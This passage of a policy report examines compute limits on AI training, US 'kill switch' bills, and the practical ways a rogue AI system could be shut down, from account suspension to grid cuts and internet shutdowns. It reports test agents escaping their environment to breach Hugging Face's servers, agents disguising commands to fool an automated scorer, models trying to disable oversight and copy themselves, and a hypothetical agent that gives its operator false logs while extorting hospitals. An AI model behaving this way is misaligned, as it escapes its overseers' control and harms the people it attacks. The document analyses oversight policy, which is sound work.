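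The faster algorithms improve, the faster a limit weakens. If algorithms become *r* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years the same capability takes *r*ᵗ times less compute. Estimates of *r* range from about 3 to about 60. Scher and colleagues use 3, a historical average from Ho and colleagues (2024), and Aguirre cites a similar figure of 2.5 for image recognition. The evidence for 60 is much weaker, so that figure is best treated as a stress test. The table applies rates of 3 and 60 to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and to Buterin's emergency cut.

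| | Progress of 3 times a year | Progress of 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in compute needed after three years | 27 times | 216,000 times |
| Compute then needed to train the model | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Training time on 16 H100s | 27 days | 5 minutes |
| Time until progress offsets a 90 percent cut | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| Time until progress offsets a 99 percent cut | 4.2 years | 13 months |

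At the lower rate, a fixed limit lasts for a few years. After three years, a group with 16 H100s could complete in under a month a training run that the agreement is meant to put out of its reach, though the run would still be large enough to require permission. After a little over four years, the run would take less than 10²² FLOP and no longer require permission. Buterin's pause would do better, because the effect of even a 90 percent cut would last longer than the one or two years he wants. His rule of thumb implies a similar lifespan, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He calls both liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps.

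At the higher rate, a fixed limit is almost useless. The computing power needed to train the model would fall below the permission threshold in just over a year, and in three years a home computer with enough memory could train it overnight. A 90 percent cut would lose its effect before the first year of the pause ended.

Both columns probably overstate progress under a strict limit, because the estimates cover years in which companies had plenty of chips and were free to experiment with them. A 90 percent cut would leave researchers far less compute for experiments, which would probably slow progress. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another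 such jump could undermine a limit before officials had time to adjust it.

By November 2026, Buterin was citing algorithmic progress as a reason to slow down. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports his view that better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. If so, forgoing the bigger ones would delay progress by only about two years, and he thinks the world could use that time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. This argument supports a delay, but it gives no reason to think that a limit on hardware could hold AI at one level indefinitely.

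### Lower thresholds and restricted research

Scher and colleagues have two answers to the objection. One is to keep lowering the thresholds. The technical body would work out how far by studying the medium-sized training runs that the agreement permits and testing new models in secret. Developers may also have useful data. According to *AI #197*, an edition of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If scores kept improving while training compute stayed the same, officials would have a sign that their threshold was too high.

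The head of the technical body could immediately lower a threshold for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. After that, the change would lapse unless both the United States and China supported it. A government that doubted the evidence could therefore restore the old threshold by withholding its support.

Lower thresholds also bring more people under the rules. To keep up with threefold yearly progress, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and just over half of one after three. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft that the institute published in May 2026, puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. After three years, people might therefore have to register as few as two to six ordinary PCs kept in one place. If progress were 60-fold a year, the rules would reach home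 users within about a year. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if governments could do it.

Their other answer is to slow progress, which is why the draft restricts research as well as training. If a ban cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to, say, 1.2, a fixed limit would weaken over three years by a factor of 1.7 instead of 27. Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve this. The number of people to watch at the centre of the field would be manageable, since the authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

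Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but necessary here. Officials from the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Governments would have to punish banned work severely enough to deter it, and the draft mentions precedents that include prison. US courts might not allow all of this. The draft takes as a model the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

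Society would also lose some of the research's benefits. An algorithm that makes dangerous AI cheaper to train may make a medical model cheaper too, and a ban on more efficient AI chips would keep electricity use higher than it needs to be. The exemption for specific applications would help only where officials could separate a useful method from a general one. Scher and colleagues cite American export rules on encryption, which the government used until 1996 to hold back private use of cryptography, as a way to contain research. The precedent is discouraging, because the same techniques now protect online banking and shopping.

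Even a strict ban would leave gaps. A large secret project needs many researchers and chips, so a determined intelligence service would probably notice it. But a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. If that approach worked, neither the limit on training nor the register of chips would apply to it.

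## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

A law that lets officials stop an AI system must specify which officials can act, which systems they can stop and what evidence they need. The United States has no federal law written for this purpose, so when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, it used a power meant for exports. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed attempt to write such a framework.

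### Companies and systems under the AI Kill Switch Act

The law covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This includes companies that build products on somebody else's model. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A model that cost about $6 million to train, as DeepSeek's did, would fall outside the law however capable it was.

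The wording leaves unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. If it applies to each model separately, a developer that released a model in March 2026 would escape the law until January 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. By then, the developer might have replaced it with a newer one. Applying the test to all of the company's large models together would close this gap.

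The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could close this gap itself. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the law taking effect, and every year after. Each time, it would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how the developer makes the weights available.

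### What counts as an incident

Officials could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is when the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The other kinds require no harm. One is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, though the bill does not specify whether the AI or a person must do the interfering. Another is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last is loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission,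 or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The definition of loss of control, read literally, covers many ordinary malfunctions. An AI agent that reorganises a company's database after someone told it not to is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The main safeguard against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Roll Call reported that CISA would also set the rules for which security incidents count, but the text lets it set such rules only for companies and systems. Unless Congress adds a threshold, officials and then judges would have to decide how much unintended behaviour is too much.

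The bill is also narrower than some of its supporters suggest, because it allows the government to issue an order only after an incident. In the announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But the phrase "credible risk" appears in the text only in the list of matters officials must consider when they write rules about the controls companies need to have.

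### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

An order could require a company to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The bill also describes milder measures, such as slowing a model's answers, reducing its compute, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. When writing the rules, officials would have to consider these measures but not adopt them, so the graduated response the sponsors announced is not guaranteed. Still, the list of possible orders is open-ended, and the proportionality requirement would often favour slowing a model over shutting it down.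 The list does not include halting the training of a new model.

The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm to the secretary that it had obeyed, all as soon as practicable. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, though the bill sets no deadline. Non-public material that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never see much of the evidence.

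A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order, which would have no expiry date, unlike the 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft agreement. The bill would give only the company a right to appeal, even though a hospital that depended on the model might lose more than the company would.

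Fines could reach $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue for a company at the qualifying minimum. But officials could impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so in an emergency they would probably get faster results by asking the Attorney General to seek a court order.

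### The bill and the Hugging Face breach

The bill's emergency power is poorly suited to both events its sponsors cited, the Hugging Face breach and the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

The bill covers only incidents that occur outside red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing, and the breach began during a test. Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach was a warning of what could happen elsewhere but would not necessarily have activated the law. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. A government lawyer could argue that the test legally ended when they got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still working on the task they were given in the test.

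That reply would also help OpenAI on goals. According to Roll Call, the company said the test prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation. If the agents pursued the assigned goal by forbidden means, it is debatable whether they had a goal OpenAI did not intend. The harm trigger would not settle the matter, since nobody died and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million.

A second reason for doubt, according to Broadband Breakfast, is that covered systems are those a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the work. The text is less clear about this than about testing. It includes offering a system to others in its definition of a company, but its definition of a system mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI might therefore qualify through its commercial models and then be responsible for an unreleased one as well, a point lawmakers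 could settle by adding a sentence.

Even if the law had applied, the reporting deadline would have been a problem. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, about three weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI made the incident public much sooner, but the law would not have required it to.

In June, the Commerce Department acted on a report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. A weakness is not a covered incident, and nothing in the public account suggests that one had occurred. Even with the new law in force, officials who wanted to act on the same evidence would probably have to use export controls again.

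The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend access for particular accounts, users and patterns of use. This would make some future orders less disruptive, but it would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because identifying a risky account is different from checking a passport.

### Leaving the decision with the company

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would not give the government the power to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes mechanisms that could slow AI agents as well as stop them. Kennedy is a Republican from Louisiana. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, has a bill in the House.

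On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

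Paul's objection applies less to Lieu's bill, whose financial thresholds would exclude most medical software makers. It still has some force, because a small company's prescription tool may run on a large company's model. The small company would have no duty to build a switch, but its tool would stop working if the model were shut down.

Kennedy's approach gives the government no new emergency power. It leaves the shutdown decision with the people who understand the system best, who also have the most to lose from stopping it. After the first alert in June, OpenAI's staff advised that the hacking test could continue, and a legal duty to maintain a switch would not have changed that advice. An outside official might have been more cautious, but would have known about the alert only if OpenAI had reported it.

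### Powers in Europe and California

The closest existing equivalent is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, equal to 30 days of fines at the highest American rate.

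The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk without waiting for a minimum number of deaths. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation, and the Commission may talk to the developer before making any request. This process suits a product that turns out to be unsafe over weeks or months, but it is less suited to an attack that lasts three days because the power has no emergency timetable. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so Europe has a gap much like the one in Lieu's bill.

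American states have fewer legal powers to use. Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an order on September 18, 2026, but a governor's executive order mainly directs the state's own agencies. New duties for private companies, backed by fines like those in Lieu's bill, would normally need a law. Lieu has used the prospect of state action to argue for his own approach. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 9 he asked whether industry would prefer rules from the federal government or from 50 states.

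### Early and late triggers

All of these schemes have to specify how much evidence is enough. A trigger based on harm is relatively easy to verify, because officials can count deaths and estimate losses and would find it hard to invent ten deaths as a pretext. But they would also have to establish that an AI system caused the harm and that nobody intended what it did, which could take weeks. By then the order might be too late to matter, particularly if somebody had copied the weights.

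Warning signs appear sooner and are more common. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, says in the sponsors' announcement that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He offers this as a reason for a shutdown power, but it is equally a reason to expect that a trigger based on such behaviour would go off often, sometimes for models that millions of people use safely every day. Most of these would be false alarms, since real catastrophes are rare.

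Exempting tests makes sense because if bad results could lead to a shutdown, companies would have an incentive to test less often or less harshly, and everyone would know less about the danger. But tests are also where dangerous behaviour is likely to appear first. Congress could keep the exemption for anything that stays inside the test environment and end it once an agent reaches somebody else's computers. That would protect honest testing and still cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

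Some proposals would have officials act earlier. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, under which the National Security Agency would review the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to find out whether a model could launch cyberattacks or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. No customers depend on a model before its release, so mistakenly blocking it then would do less harm than mistakenly shutting it down later. The review would not catch dangers that appear only after release, and it might not catch an accident during the developer's own testing. Under the Frontier Act's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk", officials could act after release and before harm, but they would have to predict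 a catastrophe.

The standard of evidence could also depend on how much harm a stop would do. Even weak evidence justified pausing OpenAI's hacking test, because no customer relied on it. If a model runs payment systems, stopping it on equally weak evidence could do more harm than good, though it might be reasonable to throttle it or suspend a few accounts while officials investigate. Lieu's bill leaves room for this, since its rules could match the response to the severity and immediacy of a risk. But the secretary could not order even a small throttle in response to a warning unless the warning itself met the definition of an incident.

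### RAND's attribution exercise

Evidence that an attack is under way may not reveal who is behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, studied this problem at RAND, an American research institute, with an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In each of four runs, participants acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They had to work out what the attack meant for American security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

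Participants recommended very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. They therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly.

A government that blames China for an attack may want to threaten retaliation, while one that blames a rogue AI may need China's help to find and switch off the computers the AI is using. Threatening China first would make that help less likely. If the government mistook a Chinese attack for the work of a rogue AI, it might shut down AI systems that its own defenders were using.

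Many participants also thought that the United States lacked the ability to respond to such an attack. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the agents had spread through so many systems. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

Four runs of one scenario cannot show how often such attacks will happen or how a real president would decide. The pessimism about stopping the agents is also partly a result of the design, which assumed that they had already spread widely. The finding about attribution is better supported, because the Hugging Face breach posed the same problem on a small scale nine months later. Four days passed between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own.

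Under Lieu's bill, officials would need attribution for practical as well as strategic reasons, because the secretary's order would go to the company responsible for the system. During those four days in July, they would not have known where to send it. The bill would let CISA investigate and demand documents, but in this case the company that had caused the problem came forward. An attacker running stolen weights would have no reason to do so.

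### Objections to the bills

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October 2026 article for the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier objected that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would switch off and when it would be justified.

Taken together, the bills support their first point, since the decision would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce or the companies themselves, depending on which bill passed. Lieu's bill on its own is clearer, because it names an official and sets out the procedure. It is less clear about what an order would switch off, because stopping one model could also stop many products built on it, and officials might not have a list of them. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. Its harm trigger has precise numbers, but its definition of loss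 of control could cover anything from a minor malfunction to a catastrophe.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government should have this power at all. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published a week after the bill was introduced, that by most accounts OpenAI's system followed someone's instructions and found security flaws along the way. He accepts that companies may sometimes need to switch off their own systems. But he thinks it very unlikely that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and more likely that they would misuse it or cause unforeseen problems.

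The Hugging Face timeline supports Thierer's point about speed. The attack ended three days before its victim announced it, and no procedure that began with a report to Washington would have interrupted it. A shutdown power would be more useful against a continuing danger, such as a model that keeps attacking new targets while its developer hesitates. Thierer's description of the breach is a less persuasive reason for calm, because a system that causes damage while following instructions can be as dangerous as one that ignores them.

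Thierer also expects a federal requirement to become a false baseline of safety, which companies would meet but not try to exceed. He points to commercial drones, where years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the market, and warns that American law does not bind Chinese developers. The drone comparison fits Gottheimer's review before release better than Lieu's bill, which would let companies launch products without permission. Maintaining a working off switch is also a modest demand for companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a model. The harm to competition would come mainly from customers who feared losing a service without notice.

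His last objection is that a switch for a communications technology is extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands and raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Reason reports that a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears. The limits in Lieu's bill, such as consultation, proportionality and court review, would constrain an abusive order, but the order would stay in force while the company waited for the secretary to answer its petition.

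The sponsors made their case before these objections appeared, so it addresses them only in part. On competition, Moran said that AI should keep advancing, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argued that good brakes allow cars to go fast. He thinks customers will trust companies that can stop their own systems, especially in high-stakes markets. In response to the idea that companies can be left to handle the matter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees they can shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that the bill was common sense. None of these statements addresses Thierer's concern about misuse.

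### Prospects in Congress

Support for Lieu's bill has grown since July. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists at least 11 cosponsors by October 5, including two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he will be their fourth-ranking member from January. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

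It also competes with a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, which Semafor reported in September was the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said the Senate bill addresses catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is narrower than loss of control.

The midterm elections improved the odds of passing AI legislation in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AP notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of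 the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported the bill, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

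## Carrying out the order

If Congress passed one of these bills, the official who signed an order would still depend on other people to carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues call these people intervention owners, meaning whoever has technical control over a particular way of stopping a system. The owner may be the company that built the AI, but it could also be an internet provider, or a data-centre company that has never dealt with the developer.

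### Narrow and broad ways to stop a system

Suspending an account is usually the least disruptive measure, because the company that hosts the model can do it without affecting other customers. But the company has to know which account is responsible, and a system that runs on its own copy of the weights doesn't need an account. The company can instead withdraw the model, which doesn't require identifying anyone but cuts off every customer. Withdrawal has no effect on copies that run on other people's hardware.

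Internet providers control much of the network and can block a single address or cut the connections of a large group. A system that loses its connection keeps running but can no longer reach its targets, which may be enough in an emergency. Data-centre operators control the chips, since the remote licensing that Aguirre and Buterin want is not yet in place. An operator can disconnect one chip or close the whole site without the developer's help, but closing the site also stops every other tenant's work. Utilities and grid operators control the electricity, but they supply it to whole buildings, not particular programs.

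At several of these levels, an order can be narrow or broad, so the level alone does not determine how much damage the order does. Disconnecting a single chip may affect one customer, while withdrawing a popular model affects millions.

Broad measures can deal with more kinds of incident, largely because they require less information. Officials need to know who is using a model and how before they can suspend an account, but they can close a data centre knowing only that the system is inside. With so little information, they would also cut off everyone else who uses the data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a malicious person using a commercial model, whom the companies involved could block by restricting access or filtering internet addresses. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and the organisations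 that control them would have to coordinate. Spending an hour tracing the agent first could spare thousands of bystanders, but the agent would keep operating during that time.

Before choosing a measure, an official would have to find out where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive remedy is, who controls that remedy and how to reach them. Someone would then have to check that the remedy had worked. OpenAI had trouble with this check in July, when its staff at first overlooked a saved version of the models they were shutting down.

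### Six steps of escalation

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American officials could do if nobody stopped an AI system voluntarily. The white paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on October 28, arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

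| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has passwords, keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
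| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

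Some evidence already points to trouble at the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and agents have acquired credentials their operators did not know about. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents disguising their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person, so this is weak evidence that they would hide from somebody trying to shut them down, but better evidence that officials can't assume an agent's own records are accurate.

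The early steps can fail if the developer refuses to act or no longer can, if the system has compromised the developer's tools, or if people take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent. A capable system might cause several at once by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order a shutdown.

If each of four safeguards has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a single cause can defeat all of them, the figure could be close to one in ten. Adding a fifth safeguard then helps much less, unless it is immune to that cause. Cutting the power supply therefore seems attractive as a last resort, because it does not rely on the AI's software or its developer.

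### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues base their case for a power cut on a moderately capable system running in an identifiable place. They do not base it on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might ignore legal obstacles.

In one example, a developer licenses the weights of an advanced model to a mid-sized firm. The firm adapts the model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a colocation data centre, a building that houses computing equipment for many companies. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

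Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments from them. It adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also supplies the firm with false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The firm could stop the agent but does not know it should. The developer may be willing to stop it but has no access to the machines. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's accounts, so revoking the known ones would not be enough. The data-centre operator could switch off the right equipment but might hesitate to cut off a paying customer whose records look normal. A court could order the operator to act, and Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic option when companies do not act voluntarily. They consider cutting grid power a weak fallback at best.

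Lieu's bill would probably not fix this. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one system, so the bill would not cover the company that runs the agent. It might cover the developer, but the developer cannot carry out the order. The data-centre operator can, but the bill would probably not cover a company that only rents out space and does not offer the AI to anyone. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

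The example is invented, and each step was written to fail, so it can't show how often such a case would arise. It also makes the officials' task easier in one respect, because the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Inference needs so little hardware that an agent can run in many places, which are smaller and harder to see than the sites that train models.

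### Why a power cut is slow and unreliable

According to Colgan and colleagues, if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an AI system by cutting the power, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. The researchers identify five ways such an order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

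Vox points out that even ordinary products such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. If officials cut the power to one centre, the work might only move to another.

Backup power is a more basic obstacle. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Virginia has had two large incidents of this kind, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. About 70 data centres left the grid when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and around 40 did so after another line malfunctioned in February 2025. Many data centres switch to backup power automatically when they detect a disturbance, and they reconnect when the grid is stable again.

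If an official ordered a utility to disconnect a data centre, the outage would trigger a backup power system designed to keep the computers running. The order would have to cover the generators too, and somebody would have to go to the site or persuade its operator to turn them off. An operator willing to do that could have switched off the AI's servers in the first place.

The Virginia incidents also exposed a danger to other electricity customers. Supply and demand on a grid have to match closely, and a sudden fall in demand can damage equipment or cause power plants to fail. Each incident involved less than 2,000 megawatts, and the grid operator, PJM Interconnection, handled both by quickly reducing supply. A senior PJM official said they had caused concern but no emergency, and wondered what would happen with 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Cutting off one building would not cause this problem,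 but an order to disconnect every large data centre in a region might, unless the grid operator had time to prepare.

Officials may not know in advance how a particular site will respond. A working group at NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that some data centres do not share enough information about when they switch to backup power, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

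Some new sites will depend on the grid much less. FOX 13's *Why new Utah data centers are building 'off-the-grid' energy* describes research on seven data centres under construction in Utah, which together will use nearly three times as much energy as all the existing ones in the state. More than half of that energy will come from the sites' own supply. One planned project would connect directly to a natural gas pipeline. Officials would have to stop the gas or the generators to cut off a site like that, because an order to the local utility would achieve little.

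### Emergency powers over electricity

The federal government's emergency powers over electricity are meant to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants or transmission equipment during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, discusses the department's use of this power for the Campbell power plant in Michigan, which regulators had decided was not needed. The case suggests that officials can interpret "emergency" broadly, but it does not extend the power to disconnecting customers.

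Spotlight PA (2026) reports that officials have generally used these orders to let generators run as much as possible in extreme weather. In the summer of 2026, orders also gave grid operators some authority over data centres, but the operators said the season's heatwaves had not yet forced them to use it. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to use their backup supplies if necessary.

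This is the closest thing to a federal power to take a data centre off the grid, but it would not stop an AI. It frees electricity for other people by moving the data centre onto its generators, which can keep the computers running. An official dealing with a dangerous AI would also need to have the generators shut off.

Grid operators have limited authority of their own. In August 2026 PJM proposed a procedure to make data centres use backup generators when electricity supplies ran dangerously low. It also said it lacked the authority to curtail their power, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, as Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

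Texas is a partial exception. Compute Law Blog lists a state law, SB 6, that makes customers using more than 75 megawatts reduce their demand during grid emergencies. A rogue AI would not count as a grid emergency unless it attacked the grid, and an agent that needs only a few racks of servers could run in a building that uses far less than 75 megawatts.

There is also disagreement over which government has authority. The Department of Energy has claimed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can set procedures for connecting data centres to the grid. Law360 notes that this appears to conflict with the long-held view that only states can regulate retail electricity sales. Mark Christie, a former chairman of the commission, called the idea a great intrusion on state authority. The dispute concerns new connections, but a company facing disconnection could raise the same objection in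 court. The AI might keep running while the judges considered the case.

### Stopping a system that has spread across the world

All of these measures assume that officials can go to a particular building. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) instead considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. He examines three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people often propose such extreme measures as though they were workable.

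#### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

Detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse could damage the computers running the AI or the power and communications equipment those computers need.

To work, the pulse would have to be strong enough to damage equipment inside buildings. Vermeer thinks the effect is highly uncertain and nobody could measure it properly without setting off a real pulse. A metal-sided building with no windows weakens the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might harm the electricity grid more than the data centres.

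One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is strong over only about a tenth of that area. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

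The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. People would lose much of their electricity, computing and communications, so an AI that survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups could end up in a stronger position. Other nuclear powers would have to believe that the weapons were not aimed at them. Without advance communication, Vermeer writes, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and they might retaliate. If officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the electricity there would probably be better.

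#### A global internet shutdown

Authorities would shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer examines interference with the routing system, which finds paths for data between networks; the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses; and the physical connections.

To stop internet routing, the US government would need to control nearly all of the largest network companies at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the country. Automatic systems in the networks would also detect large disruptions and try to reverse them. A capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

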